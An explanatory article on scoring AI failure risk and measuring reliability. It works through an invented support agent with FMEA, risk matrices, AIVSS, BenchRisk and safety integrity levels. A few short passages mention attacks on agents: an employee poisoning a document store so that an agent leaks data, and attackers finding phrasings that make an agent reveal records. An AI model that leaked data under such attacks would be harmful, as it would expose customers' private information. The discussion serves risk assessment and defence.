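# Risk, Severity and Reliability in AI Systems: Scoring Single Failures and Measuring Whole Systems

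## What do failure, severity, risk and reliability mean for an AI system?

An AI system that serves the public fails in many ways, and the failures differ in how often they happen and how much damage they do. Two measures are commonly used to describe them. A risk score covers one kind of failure and usually multiplies its probability by its severity. A severe-failure rate covers the whole system and measures how often failures occur at or above a stated severity. The score comes from risk analysis and the rate from reliability engineering. Both fields are older than language models, and their vocabularies overlap in confusing ways.

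An invented example helps define these terms. A company runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can read customer accounts and issue refunds. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. It can fail in four ways, no two of which ever occur in the same conversation.

| Way of failing | Probability per conversation | Cost of one failure | Risk score per conversation | Expected number per month |
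|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Request left unresolved | 0.02 | $1 | $0.02 | 2,000 |
| B. Wrong billing advice | 0.001 | $20 | $0.02 | 100 |
| C. Unauthorised refund | 0.0001 | $200 | $0.02 | 10 |
| D. Disclosure of another customer's records | 0.000001 | $20,000 | $0.02 | 0.1 |

Every row comes to two cents per conversation, but A happens 2,000 times a month and D about once in ten months. Anyone who ranks the four by this score treats 20,000 unresolved requests as equal in importance to one leaked set of records.

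### Failures and how to count them

A failure is an occasion when the system does not provide the required service under stated conditions. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, distinguish a failure from the fault that causes it. An outdated policy document in the agent's search index is a fault. It may lie dormant for months, and the failure occurs only when a wrong answer reaches a customer. Counting faults therefore reveals little about how often a system fails. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's simplified arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that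 surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

A failure mode is a distinct way of failing, so A to D are four modes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a real counterpart to mode B in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The example simplifies by giving each mode one fixed severity. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a single mode can have several severities. A disclosure, for instance, might expose a postcode or a full payment history.

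People can disagree about what counts as a failure. When the agent hands a hard request to a human employee, one assessor might count the request as resolved and another as unresolved, and the figure of 2,000 failures a month in mode A depends on that choice. Zhao, who works through a similar billing-support case, wants the assessor to decide this beforehand, along with when a conversation ends (at an adequate answer, a hand-off, abandonment or a limit on turns). Even then, a judgement that a failure occurred can be wrong, since human reviewers disagree and AI judges have biases.

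The definition also affects which failures an improvement appears to remove. Zhao cites a comparison of several model families in which models adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors. A support agent that changed this way would replace some one-dollar failures of mode A with twenty-dollar failures of mode B, and its overall correctness score could still rise.

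Every rate also needs an exposure unit, which is what the failures are counted per. Here the unit is a conversation. For a vehicle it might be a mile, and for a coding agent a task. According to a note to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) definition *reliability of an item* (2023), the units should be clearly stated. This matters because if traffic doubled to 200,000 conversations, the monthly count of every failure mode would double with no change in the agent.

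The probabilities also depend on the system's operational profile, which is the mix of requests and conditions it meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose one conversation in ten concerns billing and the agent gives wrong advice in one billing conversation out of a hundred, which gives the 0.001 for mode B. After a price rise, billing might take up two conversations in ten, and the figure would become 0.002 with the same software. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. The average is about 87% if the scores are weighted nine to one in favour of the easier set and about 59% if the weights are reversed, so no single figure for the model's reading comprehension is right for every user.

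### From failure to harm

Harm is the damage that may follow from a failure. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards. It limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a leaked record is hardly a harm until something further happens to its owner. A wider list seems more useful for AI services. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, has one with twelve categories, including privacy, psychological harm and loss of dignity.

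Between a failure and a harm there is often something that can stop the one from becoming the other. Srivastava writes the chain as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

Each factor needs different evidence. The first requires tests under realistic use, the second requires tests that force failures and check whether the safeguards catch them, and the third requires data on consequences. In the support example, every failure leads to its full cost, so the second factor is 1. If the company added a payment hold that let staff cancel nine out of ten unauthorised refunds before any money left, the agent would still make the same mistake ten times a month. The number of logged failures would not change, but logged losses would fall sharply and the risk score of mode C would drop from $0.02 to $0.002.

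(Where the company draws the boundary of the system matters here. If the hold is part of the system, a cancelled refund is an internal error in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, and the system as a whole has not failed.)

Harm can also arise when nothing has failed, and Srivastava distinguishes two ways this happens. The first is intended behaviour, as when the agent correctly applies a refund policy that leaves a customer unable to pay the rent. The second is misuse, as when a fraudster with a stolen password gets prompt and accurate answers about somebody else's account. ISO/IEC expects designers to account for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour.

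Safety engineers have argued for decades that accidents can result from components that work as designed but interact in unsafe ways (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, and the car deck had no dividers to hold back water. The people who decided on ship design, harbour design and scheduling each acted sensibly on what they knew, but none of them saw how their choices combined. An individual also failed, since the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But his lapse alone does not explain the deaths, because a sister ship had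 earlier made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived without incident. A list of failure modes, however long, does not capture harm that comes from the way the parts interact.

### Severity as a rank and as an amount

Severity is how bad the consequence of a failure is. Some assessors measure it, while others sort consequences into ranked levels. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, notes that many applications express consequences in money, so risk is given in euros per year. OPSS's *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from the UK's product-safety regulator, describes a scheme with four categories based on factors such as whether a person can recover from an injury. Avižienis and colleagues describe two extremes for such scales. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders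 of magnitude larger, or so much larger that the two can't be compared. If a resolved request is worth a dollar or two, mode A is minor and mode D is catastrophic.

Ranks show the order of consequences but not how far apart they are. If modes A to D are given severity levels 1 to 4 and each level is multiplied by the mode's probability, mode A scores 0.02 and mode D 0.000004. A then looks 5,000 times as risky as D, although their risks in dollars were equal. The real costs rise by factors of 20, 10 and 100 from one mode to the next, and the levels don't reflect this. Srivastava therefore reports the probability of reaching a given level or worse, which requires only the order, and refuses to code ranked consequences as numbers and average them.

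Dollar amounts can be multiplied, but someone has to decide which losses to count. The $20,000 for mode D could cover the company's legal and notification costs and leave out any harm to the customer, and a reader couldn't tell from the arithmetic.

### Risk and reliability side by side

ISO/IEC defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. IEC defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval under given conditions. This definition of reliability does not include severity.

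In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For mode D, these would be how often the agent can access another customer's records, how often it reveals them, and whether anyone can contain the leak afterwards. Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity without specifying how to combine them, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording.

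One way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. The book chapter *Definitions and Terminology* defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, and traces this idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre. By that definition, the risk of each mode is two cents. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, found this misleading and preferred to speak of probability *and* consequence, because the product equates a rare, highly damaging event with a common, mild one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all".

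Kaplan and Garrick define risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. For the support agent, that set is the table above without its last two columns. Adding up the probabilities from the worst consequence downwards turns the set into a curve, now often called an exceedance curve. The expected value is only the mean of that curve. They also propose a row for scenarios nobody has thought of, which an agent that accepts free text from strangers needs. The probability for that row has to come from judgement, informed by the fact that no such event has happened yet.

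They also distinguish frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. This matters for the rare failures at the bottom of the table. The company can check the 0.02 for mode A against a week of logs, but it would wait ten months, on average, for its first case of mode D. For a long time, then, the 0.000001 mostly expresses what its engineers believe.

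Reliability can also be expressed as the probability of performing as required over an interval, as in the entry *reliability* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. For a support agent, the interval can be a number of conversations. The four probabilities sum to 0.021101, so the probability that a single conversation is free of failure is 0.978899, or about 97.9%. If conversations fail independently of one another, the probability of a hundred in a row without failure is only about 0.12.

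In a million conversations the company should expect 21,101 failures, only one of them a disclosure of records (mode D). Eliminating mode D would leave reliability at 97.9%, while halving mode A would raise it to 98.9%. Reliability in this plain sense ignores severity until somebody sets a severity threshold and counts only the failures at or above it. With the threshold at $100, modes C and D count and the failure rate is 0.000101, or about ten a month. At $1,000 only D counts, and the rate is one in a million. Zhao gives an example of a claim with a severity threshold for a billing-support model: accept the service only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or higher. The percentage is hypothetical, but the claim specifies the users, the exposure unit, the threshold and the strength of evidence required.

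### Reliability, safety and security

ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. The guide cautions against the adjective "safe" because people tend to hear it as a guarantee, and it recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". Security concerns protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability, so mode D counts against security whether an attacker provoked the disclosure or the agent made it by mistake. Mode A normally counts only against reliability.

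Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. If the support agent declined every request, modes B, C and D would vanish and mode A would occur in every conversation, at a dollar each. The agent would be about as safe as a support agent can be, but useless. High reliability is not sufficient because some harms occur without any failure. Reliability and safety still overlap, however. When the required service includes keeping records private and issuing only authorised refunds, the rate of severe failures measures part of safety. It does not cover misuse or requirements that were wrong from the start.

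Authors disagree on what each of these words means. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the Guide 51 definition of risk to AI, but they note that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability, and that another ISO standard, on risk management in organisations, includes good outcomes as well as bad. Definitions of "reliability" also vary. Zhao keeps it separate from safety and security. Pan and colleagues count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use as failures, along with correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. An agent that recognises its own uncertainty and passes the case to a human has, in their view, behaved reliably. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, work with failure rates and the mean time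 between failures, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's. Such data record whether a service is running, so they could miss all four of the support agent's failures.

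## How is the risk of a single failure scored?

The two-cent scores in the support-agent table came from known probabilities and costs, but a team about to launch a real system seldom knows either. Engineers in other industries faced this problem long before language models existed, and they worked around it by using ranks instead of measurements. Their main method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), is still the usual starting point for scoring a single failure, and much recent work on AI borrows from it.

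### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, the team goes through the system part by part and lists each way it can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to arise. Detection is rated 1 if existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure before it does damage and 10 if nothing will, so a higher rating means the failure is harder to catch. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which lies between 1 and 1,000. The team works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first and rates them again after each fix.

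Mode C, the unauthorised refund, fits well under the entry for unsafe actions in Pan and colleagues' version of FMEA for AI. Typical causes in that entry include excess permissions and a mistaken target, and the controls include an independent gate on actions and a way to roll them back. Their table has no ratings, so the ones here are invented.

The company rates the severity of a $200 loss at 6. For occurrence, it uses a scale like those carmakers have used, on which 8 means about one failure in 50, 4 means one in 10,000 and 2 means one in a million. Mode C happens once in 10,000 conversations, so its occurrence score is 4. Only a weekly check of sampled refunds would reveal it, so its detection score is 7. The risk priority number is 6 × 4 × 7 = 168. If the company adds the payment hold, the detection score might improve to 3, which would reduce the risk priority number to 72.

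The risk priority number falls, as it should, but by only 57%, while the hold cuts the expected loss from mode C by 90%.

Ratings for all four modes might look like this.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Request left unresolved | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| B. Wrong billing advice | 4 | 6 | 7 | 168 |
| C. Unauthorised refund | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
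| D. Disclosure of another customer's records | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

Wrong billing advice ties with unauthorised refunds, and leaking a customer's records comes third.

Because ranks show only order, multiplying them has no defined meaning. Suppose the company had labelled the severity of mode C as 5 instead of 6. The four modes would keep the same order of severity, but mode C's product would be 5 × 4 × 7 = 140, which would rank it below mode D. Wolters Kluwer, a commercial publisher, finds the same mistake in a sample table from the UK's aviation regulator, where the multiplied ranks imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

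Ties are also unavoidable, because the 1,000 possible combinations of the three ratings produce only 120 different products. For example, a failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2 scores 40, the same as a nuisance with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 5.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix replaces the multiplication with a grid and leaves out detection. One side lists levels of likelihood, the other severity, and each cell has a colour or a priority. A widely copied version comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard. It has four severity levels (catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible) and five likelihood levels, from frequent to improbable. Cell 1A, for example, is catastrophic and frequent. The standard classes any loss below $100,000 as negligible. All four of the support agent's failures would count as negligible unless the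 company rewrote the definitions, as people who adapt the standard for AI generally do.

The best-known critique of these grids is by Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Two of the faults Cox describes are easy to reproduce. Imagine a matrix that sorts probabilities into rare (below 1 in 10,000), occasional (up to 1 in 100) and frequent, and costs into minor (below $10), moderate (up to $1,000) and major. Three made-up failures go into it:

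| Failure | Probability | Cost | Cell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.0002 | $12 | Occasional, moderate | $0.0024 |
| Q | 0.009 | $900 | Occasional, moderate | $8.10 |
| R | 0.012 | $12 | Frequent, moderate | $0.144 |

P and Q fall in the same cell, although Q's expected loss is more than 3,000 times P's. Cox calls this range compression. R is in the same severity level as Q but one likelihood level higher, so any sensible colouring puts R at least as high as Q, and many would put it higher. Yet R's expected loss is less than 2% of Q's. According to Cox, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

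Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance on hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, points out that ranking errors occur even when probability and impact are unrelated, and that a negative correlation makes them more likely. For example, suppose probability and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, each scale is divided into low and high at 0.5, and the two values for every failure add up to 0.75. A failure with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is low on both scales and gets the lowest rating. One with values of 0.6 and 0.15 is high on one scale and gets a medium rating, even though the product of its values is smaller (0.09 versus 0.14). The same reversal occurs for every pair with one failure from each group, so the matrix always ranks these pairs in the wrong order, while random guessing would get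 half of them right.

This pattern is hardly exotic. The support agent's failures follow it, since each mode is both rarer and more expensive than the one before.

Cox also objects to the inputs, because nobody can assign a severity level objectively when consequences are uncertain, and two users may give the same risk opposite ratings. A leak of customer records, for example, could reasonably fit more than one severity level. Likelihood is easier to define. The UK's National Risk Register assigns each likelihood level a range of probabilities, with each range five times as high as the last, but it only ranks impact levels.

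### The car industry's action-priority table

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the US and the German car industry association (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook that dropped the risk priority number. Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they then look up the combination in a table that gives an action priority of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must either find an action or write down why the existing controls are good enough.

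With the ratings above, the disclosure of records gets high priority, wrong billing advice and unauthorised refunds get medium priority, and unresolved requests get low priority. This moves the disclosure from third place to first, where most companies would probably want it.

The table avoids the objection about arithmetic because it doesn't multiply the ratings, but Cox's other objections remain. Failures of very different sizes can share a priority, and one person's rating can change the result. If an assessor rated the disclosure 6 for detection instead of 8, its priority would drop to medium. A committee set the table's boundaries by judgement, with cars in mind. A company that applies them to a support agent is assuming that a severity of 9 means something comparable in both settings.

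### How AI projects score failures now

Recent AI projects use all three ideas (the product, the severity level and the lookup), sometimes within one scheme. The purest use of the product is BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks for language models rather than the models themselves. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a failure mode as a way a benchmark can mislead someone who relies on it for a real decision. It collects 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations from a review of 26 benchmarks.

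Each failure mode in BenchRisk has a severity between 0 and 1, divided into four levels that follow the military pattern. The benchmark is marginally degraded below 0.25 and degraded below 0.5. The failure is critical below 0.75 and catastrophic above that, meaning that the benchmark could immediately and permanently lose all its usefulness. Every mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0, which treats the failure as certain. A benchmark earns points for steps its makers take to lower either number.

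One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times. It has a severity of 0.8, so the risk before any mitigation is also 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restrict on-demand evaluation, and the scorers judged that this reduces the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and AILuminate receives the difference of 0.56, which McGregor and colleagues round to 0.6 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and receives no points. The effects of mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it.

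The starting value of 1.0 means the scorers don't have to make an estimate they have no data for. It also means that a failure nobody has ever observed starts with the same risk as one that spoils benchmarks every month, if the two are equally severe. A high BenchRisk score therefore shows that a benchmark's makers have taken many precautions that the scorers rate highly, but it gives little information about how often benchmarks actually mislead people. The ratings also depend on who gives them. When five of the paper's authors separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.53.

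OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. The calculation starts from a flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of ordinary software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, and then adds an uplift for what the agent is able to do:

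uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include the agent's autonomy, its access to tools and its memory between sessions, and each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 when somebody has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 when the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

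In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, in the medium band, and the agent's factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, and the final score is 8.9, at the top of the high band. Strong mitigation would lower it to 5.9.

OWASP warns that these scores are ordinal. Users shouldn't average them, and they should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical, though a difference that crosses a band boundary does matter. The advice is sound, but it fits poorly with a formula that adds half-points and multiplies the sum. Six of the worked scenarios also score between 8.9 and 10.0, although their CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, so the scores would give a security team little help in deciding which of the six problems to fix first.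 The formula also has no term for how often the agent fails in ordinary use. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to accompany the scores, which would make its approach more like the car industry's lookup table.

Other projects drop probability and keep only severity. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an early-stage auditing agent over 220 runs on synthetic company documents. They sorted their monitors' findings into the four severity levels of MIL-STD-882E, which they redefined. For example, a catastrophic finding compromises the whole process, and a critical one involves materially incorrect results. Their full method also rates probability and breadth of impact, but they routed findings on severity alone because they couldn't estimate the other two from a single test system.

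The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The 10,210 marginal ones went to automatic tracking, which left people far fewer to read, only the 243 critical ones. But 220 of those came from the simulator counting hidden Mac system files as missing documents. The researchers had also planted an error in 100 of the document sets, and the monitors' output looked the same with and without the planted errors. Severity levels decided who should read each finding, but they couldn't make up for monitors that had missed the errors.

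Severity ratings alone can also fail to distinguish between failures. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) rate twelve example failures of AI agents on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of noticing the failure in time. They rate five as critical and seven as high. They describe these ratings as illustrative, not as validated risk scores. Because no failure is rated below high, the ratings would be of limited help in deciding which ones to leave for later.

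### Can anyone know the probability of an AI failure?

All the schemes that use likelihood assume that somebody can at least roughly estimate it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that this assumption comes from hardware and doesn't carry over to AI. A relay or sensor fails at random, from wear or radiation. Engineers know what the part should do and have measured how long such parts last, so they can base an occurrence rating on a measured failure rate. Software fails systematically, because a bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return, until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf adds that FMEA examines parts one at a time and so misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

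Makers of safety-critical software grade it according to what is at stake. They identify a hazard, decide how much the software must reduce the risk, and give the software a matching integrity level, which determines how rigorously they must specify, build and test it. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, software in the most critical grade must meet 71 objectives, and software in the least critical regulated grade must meet 26. People mostly borrow the risk matrix from MIL-STD-882E, but that standard also grades software, by combining severity with the degree of control the software has instead of with a probability. By that logic, a support agent that issues refunds on its own needs stricter testing than one that drafts them for an employee to approve, even though a wrong refund costs $200 in both cases.

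Khlaaf acknowledges that rigorous methods such as formal verification and comprehensive testing are harder to apply to AI. They give confidence in ordinary software because its behaviour follows from its design, whereas the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf mainly proposes defining the conditions in which a system will operate before assessing any hazards, and assessing each intended use separately.

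Khlaaf's own framework nevertheless uses a severity-by-frequency matrix, taken from MIL-STD-882E. It describes risk as the product of probability and severity but leaves how to find the probability to future research. In a sample entry, a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups is rated 2B, meaning critical severity (2) and probable frequency (B), but the framework doesn't show how the B was chosen.

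The objection seems strongest for failures that are rare or new. A systematic fault can still produce failures at a steady rate if the requests that trigger it arrive at a steady rate. The support company can count unresolved requests in its logs without knowing why the agent leaves them unresolved, and that count is a real frequency as long as the model and the mix of requests stay the same. The company has no such count for the disclosure of records, so an occurrence rating of 2 is a guess. Pan and colleagues keep FMEA as a way to trace causes and choose controls, but they decline to calculate rates from incident reports that don't record how much the system was used.

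### The case for scoring anyway

Even so, a company with forty possible failures and two engineers has to choose which to work on first, and it won't have definitive data before launch. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticizes matrices but acknowledges that they are simple to use and that people turn to them when they have little or no data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu used data on infections from tainted blood to examine Cox's warning that a matrix can be worse than random. They accept that a matrix can promote discussion and help to tell high risks from low ones. McGregor and colleagues make a related point about checklists of good practice, which don't show what to fix first without some estimate of likelihood and severity.

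Cox, too, would keep matrices, but recommends using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. A team might treat the support agent's ratings the same way. An engineer who disagrees with the 8 for detection of leaked records can ask for the evidence behind it, which is harder to do with a colleague's general sense that leaks are under control. The team can also review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings, so that a low occurrence rating doesn't put a disastrous failure at the bottom of the list. As the logs grow, the team can replace ratings with counts.

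## How does a rate of severe failures differ from a sum of risk scores?

A team that has real counts and dollar amounts can describe the whole support agent with either of two figures. The sum of the four risk scores is the expected severity, which is $0.08 per conversation, or $8,000 a month. The severe-failure rate, at a threshold of $100, is 0.000101 per conversation, or about ten severe failures a month. Zhao treats failure probability, event rate and expected severity as distinct targets for an assessment, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

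### What a reliability claim has to state

A complete claim about the rate of severe failures specifies the users, the exposure unit, the severity threshold, the limit on the rate and the confidence that the evidence must reach. "The agent fails severely about once in 10,000 conversations" leaves out who the users are, what counts as severe and how good the evidence is. Zhao's hypothetical claim for a billing-support service, with its 2.5% limit, includes all five elements.

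The users are the customers described by a stated operational profile. Zhao also ties the claim to one version of the service, which includes the model, system prompt, document retrieval, filters, permissions and routing. The claim has a period of validity and limits on how much may change before it must be reassessed. A company that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume the old claim still holds.

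The rate depends heavily on the exposure unit, which here is one billing-dispute conversation. The support agent gives wrong advice in 1% of billing conversations, but that is only 0.1% of all conversations. If the company applied the 2.5% limit to all conversations, the agent could give wrong advice in a quarter of its billing conversations without exceeding it.

The threshold is severity 3, which Zhao illustrates with materially incorrect billing guidance, disclosure of private account information and a false report that the problem has been resolved. At the prices in the support example, incorrect guidance costs $20 and a disclosure costs $20,000, but each counts as one failure under the claim. A service with a fair number of disclosures among its failures could therefore meet the same limit as one that never does anything worse than give wrong advice. A company that cared about the difference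 would need a second claim with a higher threshold and a much lower limit.

The 2.5% limit is looser than it may sound. If each conversation independently had a 2.5% chance of ending in a severe failure, the chance of no severe failures in 28 conversations would be about 49%.

The last element is confidence, meaning how sure the assessors must be that the true rate is within the limit. The limit applies to the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. Zhao imagines a test with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The service would not pass, even though the estimate is under the 2.5% limit. This result wouldn't prove that the true rate is above the limit, only that the test was too weak to rule it out.

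Even a complete claim of this kind doesn't cover attackers. Zhao points out that attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, so their results need not follow the operational profile. If a fraudster found a phrasing that reliably made the support agent reveal records, the agent could fail far more often than its rate of one in a million under ordinary use.

### How safety engineers set such limits

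Claims of this form are routine in industrial safety. The best-known framework is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which measures failure in two ways. The probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety system can't do its job when needed. It suits systems that rarely have to act, such as a trip that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The number of dangerous failures per hour suits systems in frequent or constant use.

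In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain why there are two measures. A fault in a rarely used system can stay hidden for a long time and does no harm until a demand arrives, so engineers want to know the chance that the system is in a failed state at that moment. When a system is in constant use, a failure may lead directly to an accident, so they want to know how often it fails. The standard sets the border at one demand a year, a choice Lundteigen and Rausand put up for discussion in their slides.

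The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives these bands for the process industry's version of the standard, and Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives the same ones for IEC 61508 itself. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on testing AI systems, however, lists only the upper edge of each band. Guidance from HSE, the UK's workplace-safety regulator, puts the lowest PFD that anyone may claim at one in a million, a tenth of the figure in the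 table.

The word "dangerous" acts as a severity threshold. Closing the valve when nothing is wrong is also a failure, and the shutdown costs money, but the PFD leaves it out. Lundteigen and Rausand list the rate of these spurious trips as a separate measure. The support agent's equivalent of a spurious trip would be refusing a refund the customer was entitled to.

Severity also matters at an earlier stage, when engineers decide how often they can tolerate an accident. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, sets out the arithmetic:

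risk without protection = frequency without protection × consequence

tolerable risk = tolerable frequency × consequence

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency without protection

The consequence is the same in the first two lines, so dividing one by the other cancels it. The engineers account for severity when they choose the tolerable frequency, but severity is no longer part of the figure they then test the equipment against.

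The payment hold works the same way. Without it, the support agent makes ten unauthorised refunds a month. If the company can tolerate one a month, the hold can be allowed to fail one time in ten, which is how often it does fail. The calculation is the same whether a refund costs $200 or $2,000, although a company facing the larger loss would presumably tolerate fewer. HSE typically assumes that a human operator will also fail to take the correct action on demand one time in ten, so a company that relies on staff to catch bad refunds probably shouldn't plan on much better. HSE allows one in a hundred where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training.

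Anyone who applies these levels to AI has to use the column that matches how the system is used. The agent is in constant use, handling 100,000 conversations a month, or about 137 an hour. If it discloses records once in a million conversations, it does so about 0.00014 times an hour, which is fourteen times the highest rate allowed under SIL 1. If each conversation were instead counted as a demand, the same failure rate would be lower than SIL 4 requires.

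Lundteigen and colleagues show a related effect with the safety valve on a gas flare. They hold the tolerable frequency of an accident fixed and vary how often the valve has to act. At two demands a year, the valve can fail at most five times in a thousand demands, which is SIL 2. At twenty demands a year, the limit drops to five in ten thousand, which is SIL 3, even though the hazard and the valve's design are the same.

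Like other integrity levels, a SIL governs how developers work and is not only a measured rate. A software SIL may therefore reflect how carefully people built the software more than how often anyone has seen it fail.

Nuclear engineers use a rate called core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel in the core. A common benchmark is one in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one event, even though the containment at Three Mile Island held in most of the radioactive material. Regulators therefore set further limits for worse consequences. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* cites a UK figure of less than one in ten million a year for a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people.

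### One curve contains both figures

Limits at different severities are different points on the exceedance curve. For the support agent, a running total of the probabilities, starting with the most expensive mode, gives these points.

| Severity of at least | Failure modes counted | Probability per conversation | Expected number per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | A, B, C, D | 0.021101 | 2,110 |
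| $20 | B, C, D | 0.001101 | 110 |
| $200 | C, D | 0.000101 | 10.1 |
| $20,000 | D | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

On a graph with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, this is a staircase that descends to the right. It is flat between drops because no failure in the example has a cost between those values, such as $50. A severe-failure rate is the height of the staircase at the chosen threshold. Thresholds of $100 and $200 give the same rate because they fall on the same step. Real losses vary more, so a curve built from measured severities would have many small steps.

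Expected severity is the area under the staircase. The area consists of four rectangles, one for each step:

$1 × 0.021101 = $0.0211

$19 × 0.001101 = $0.0209

$180 × 0.000101 = $0.0182

$19,800 × 0.000001 = $0.0198

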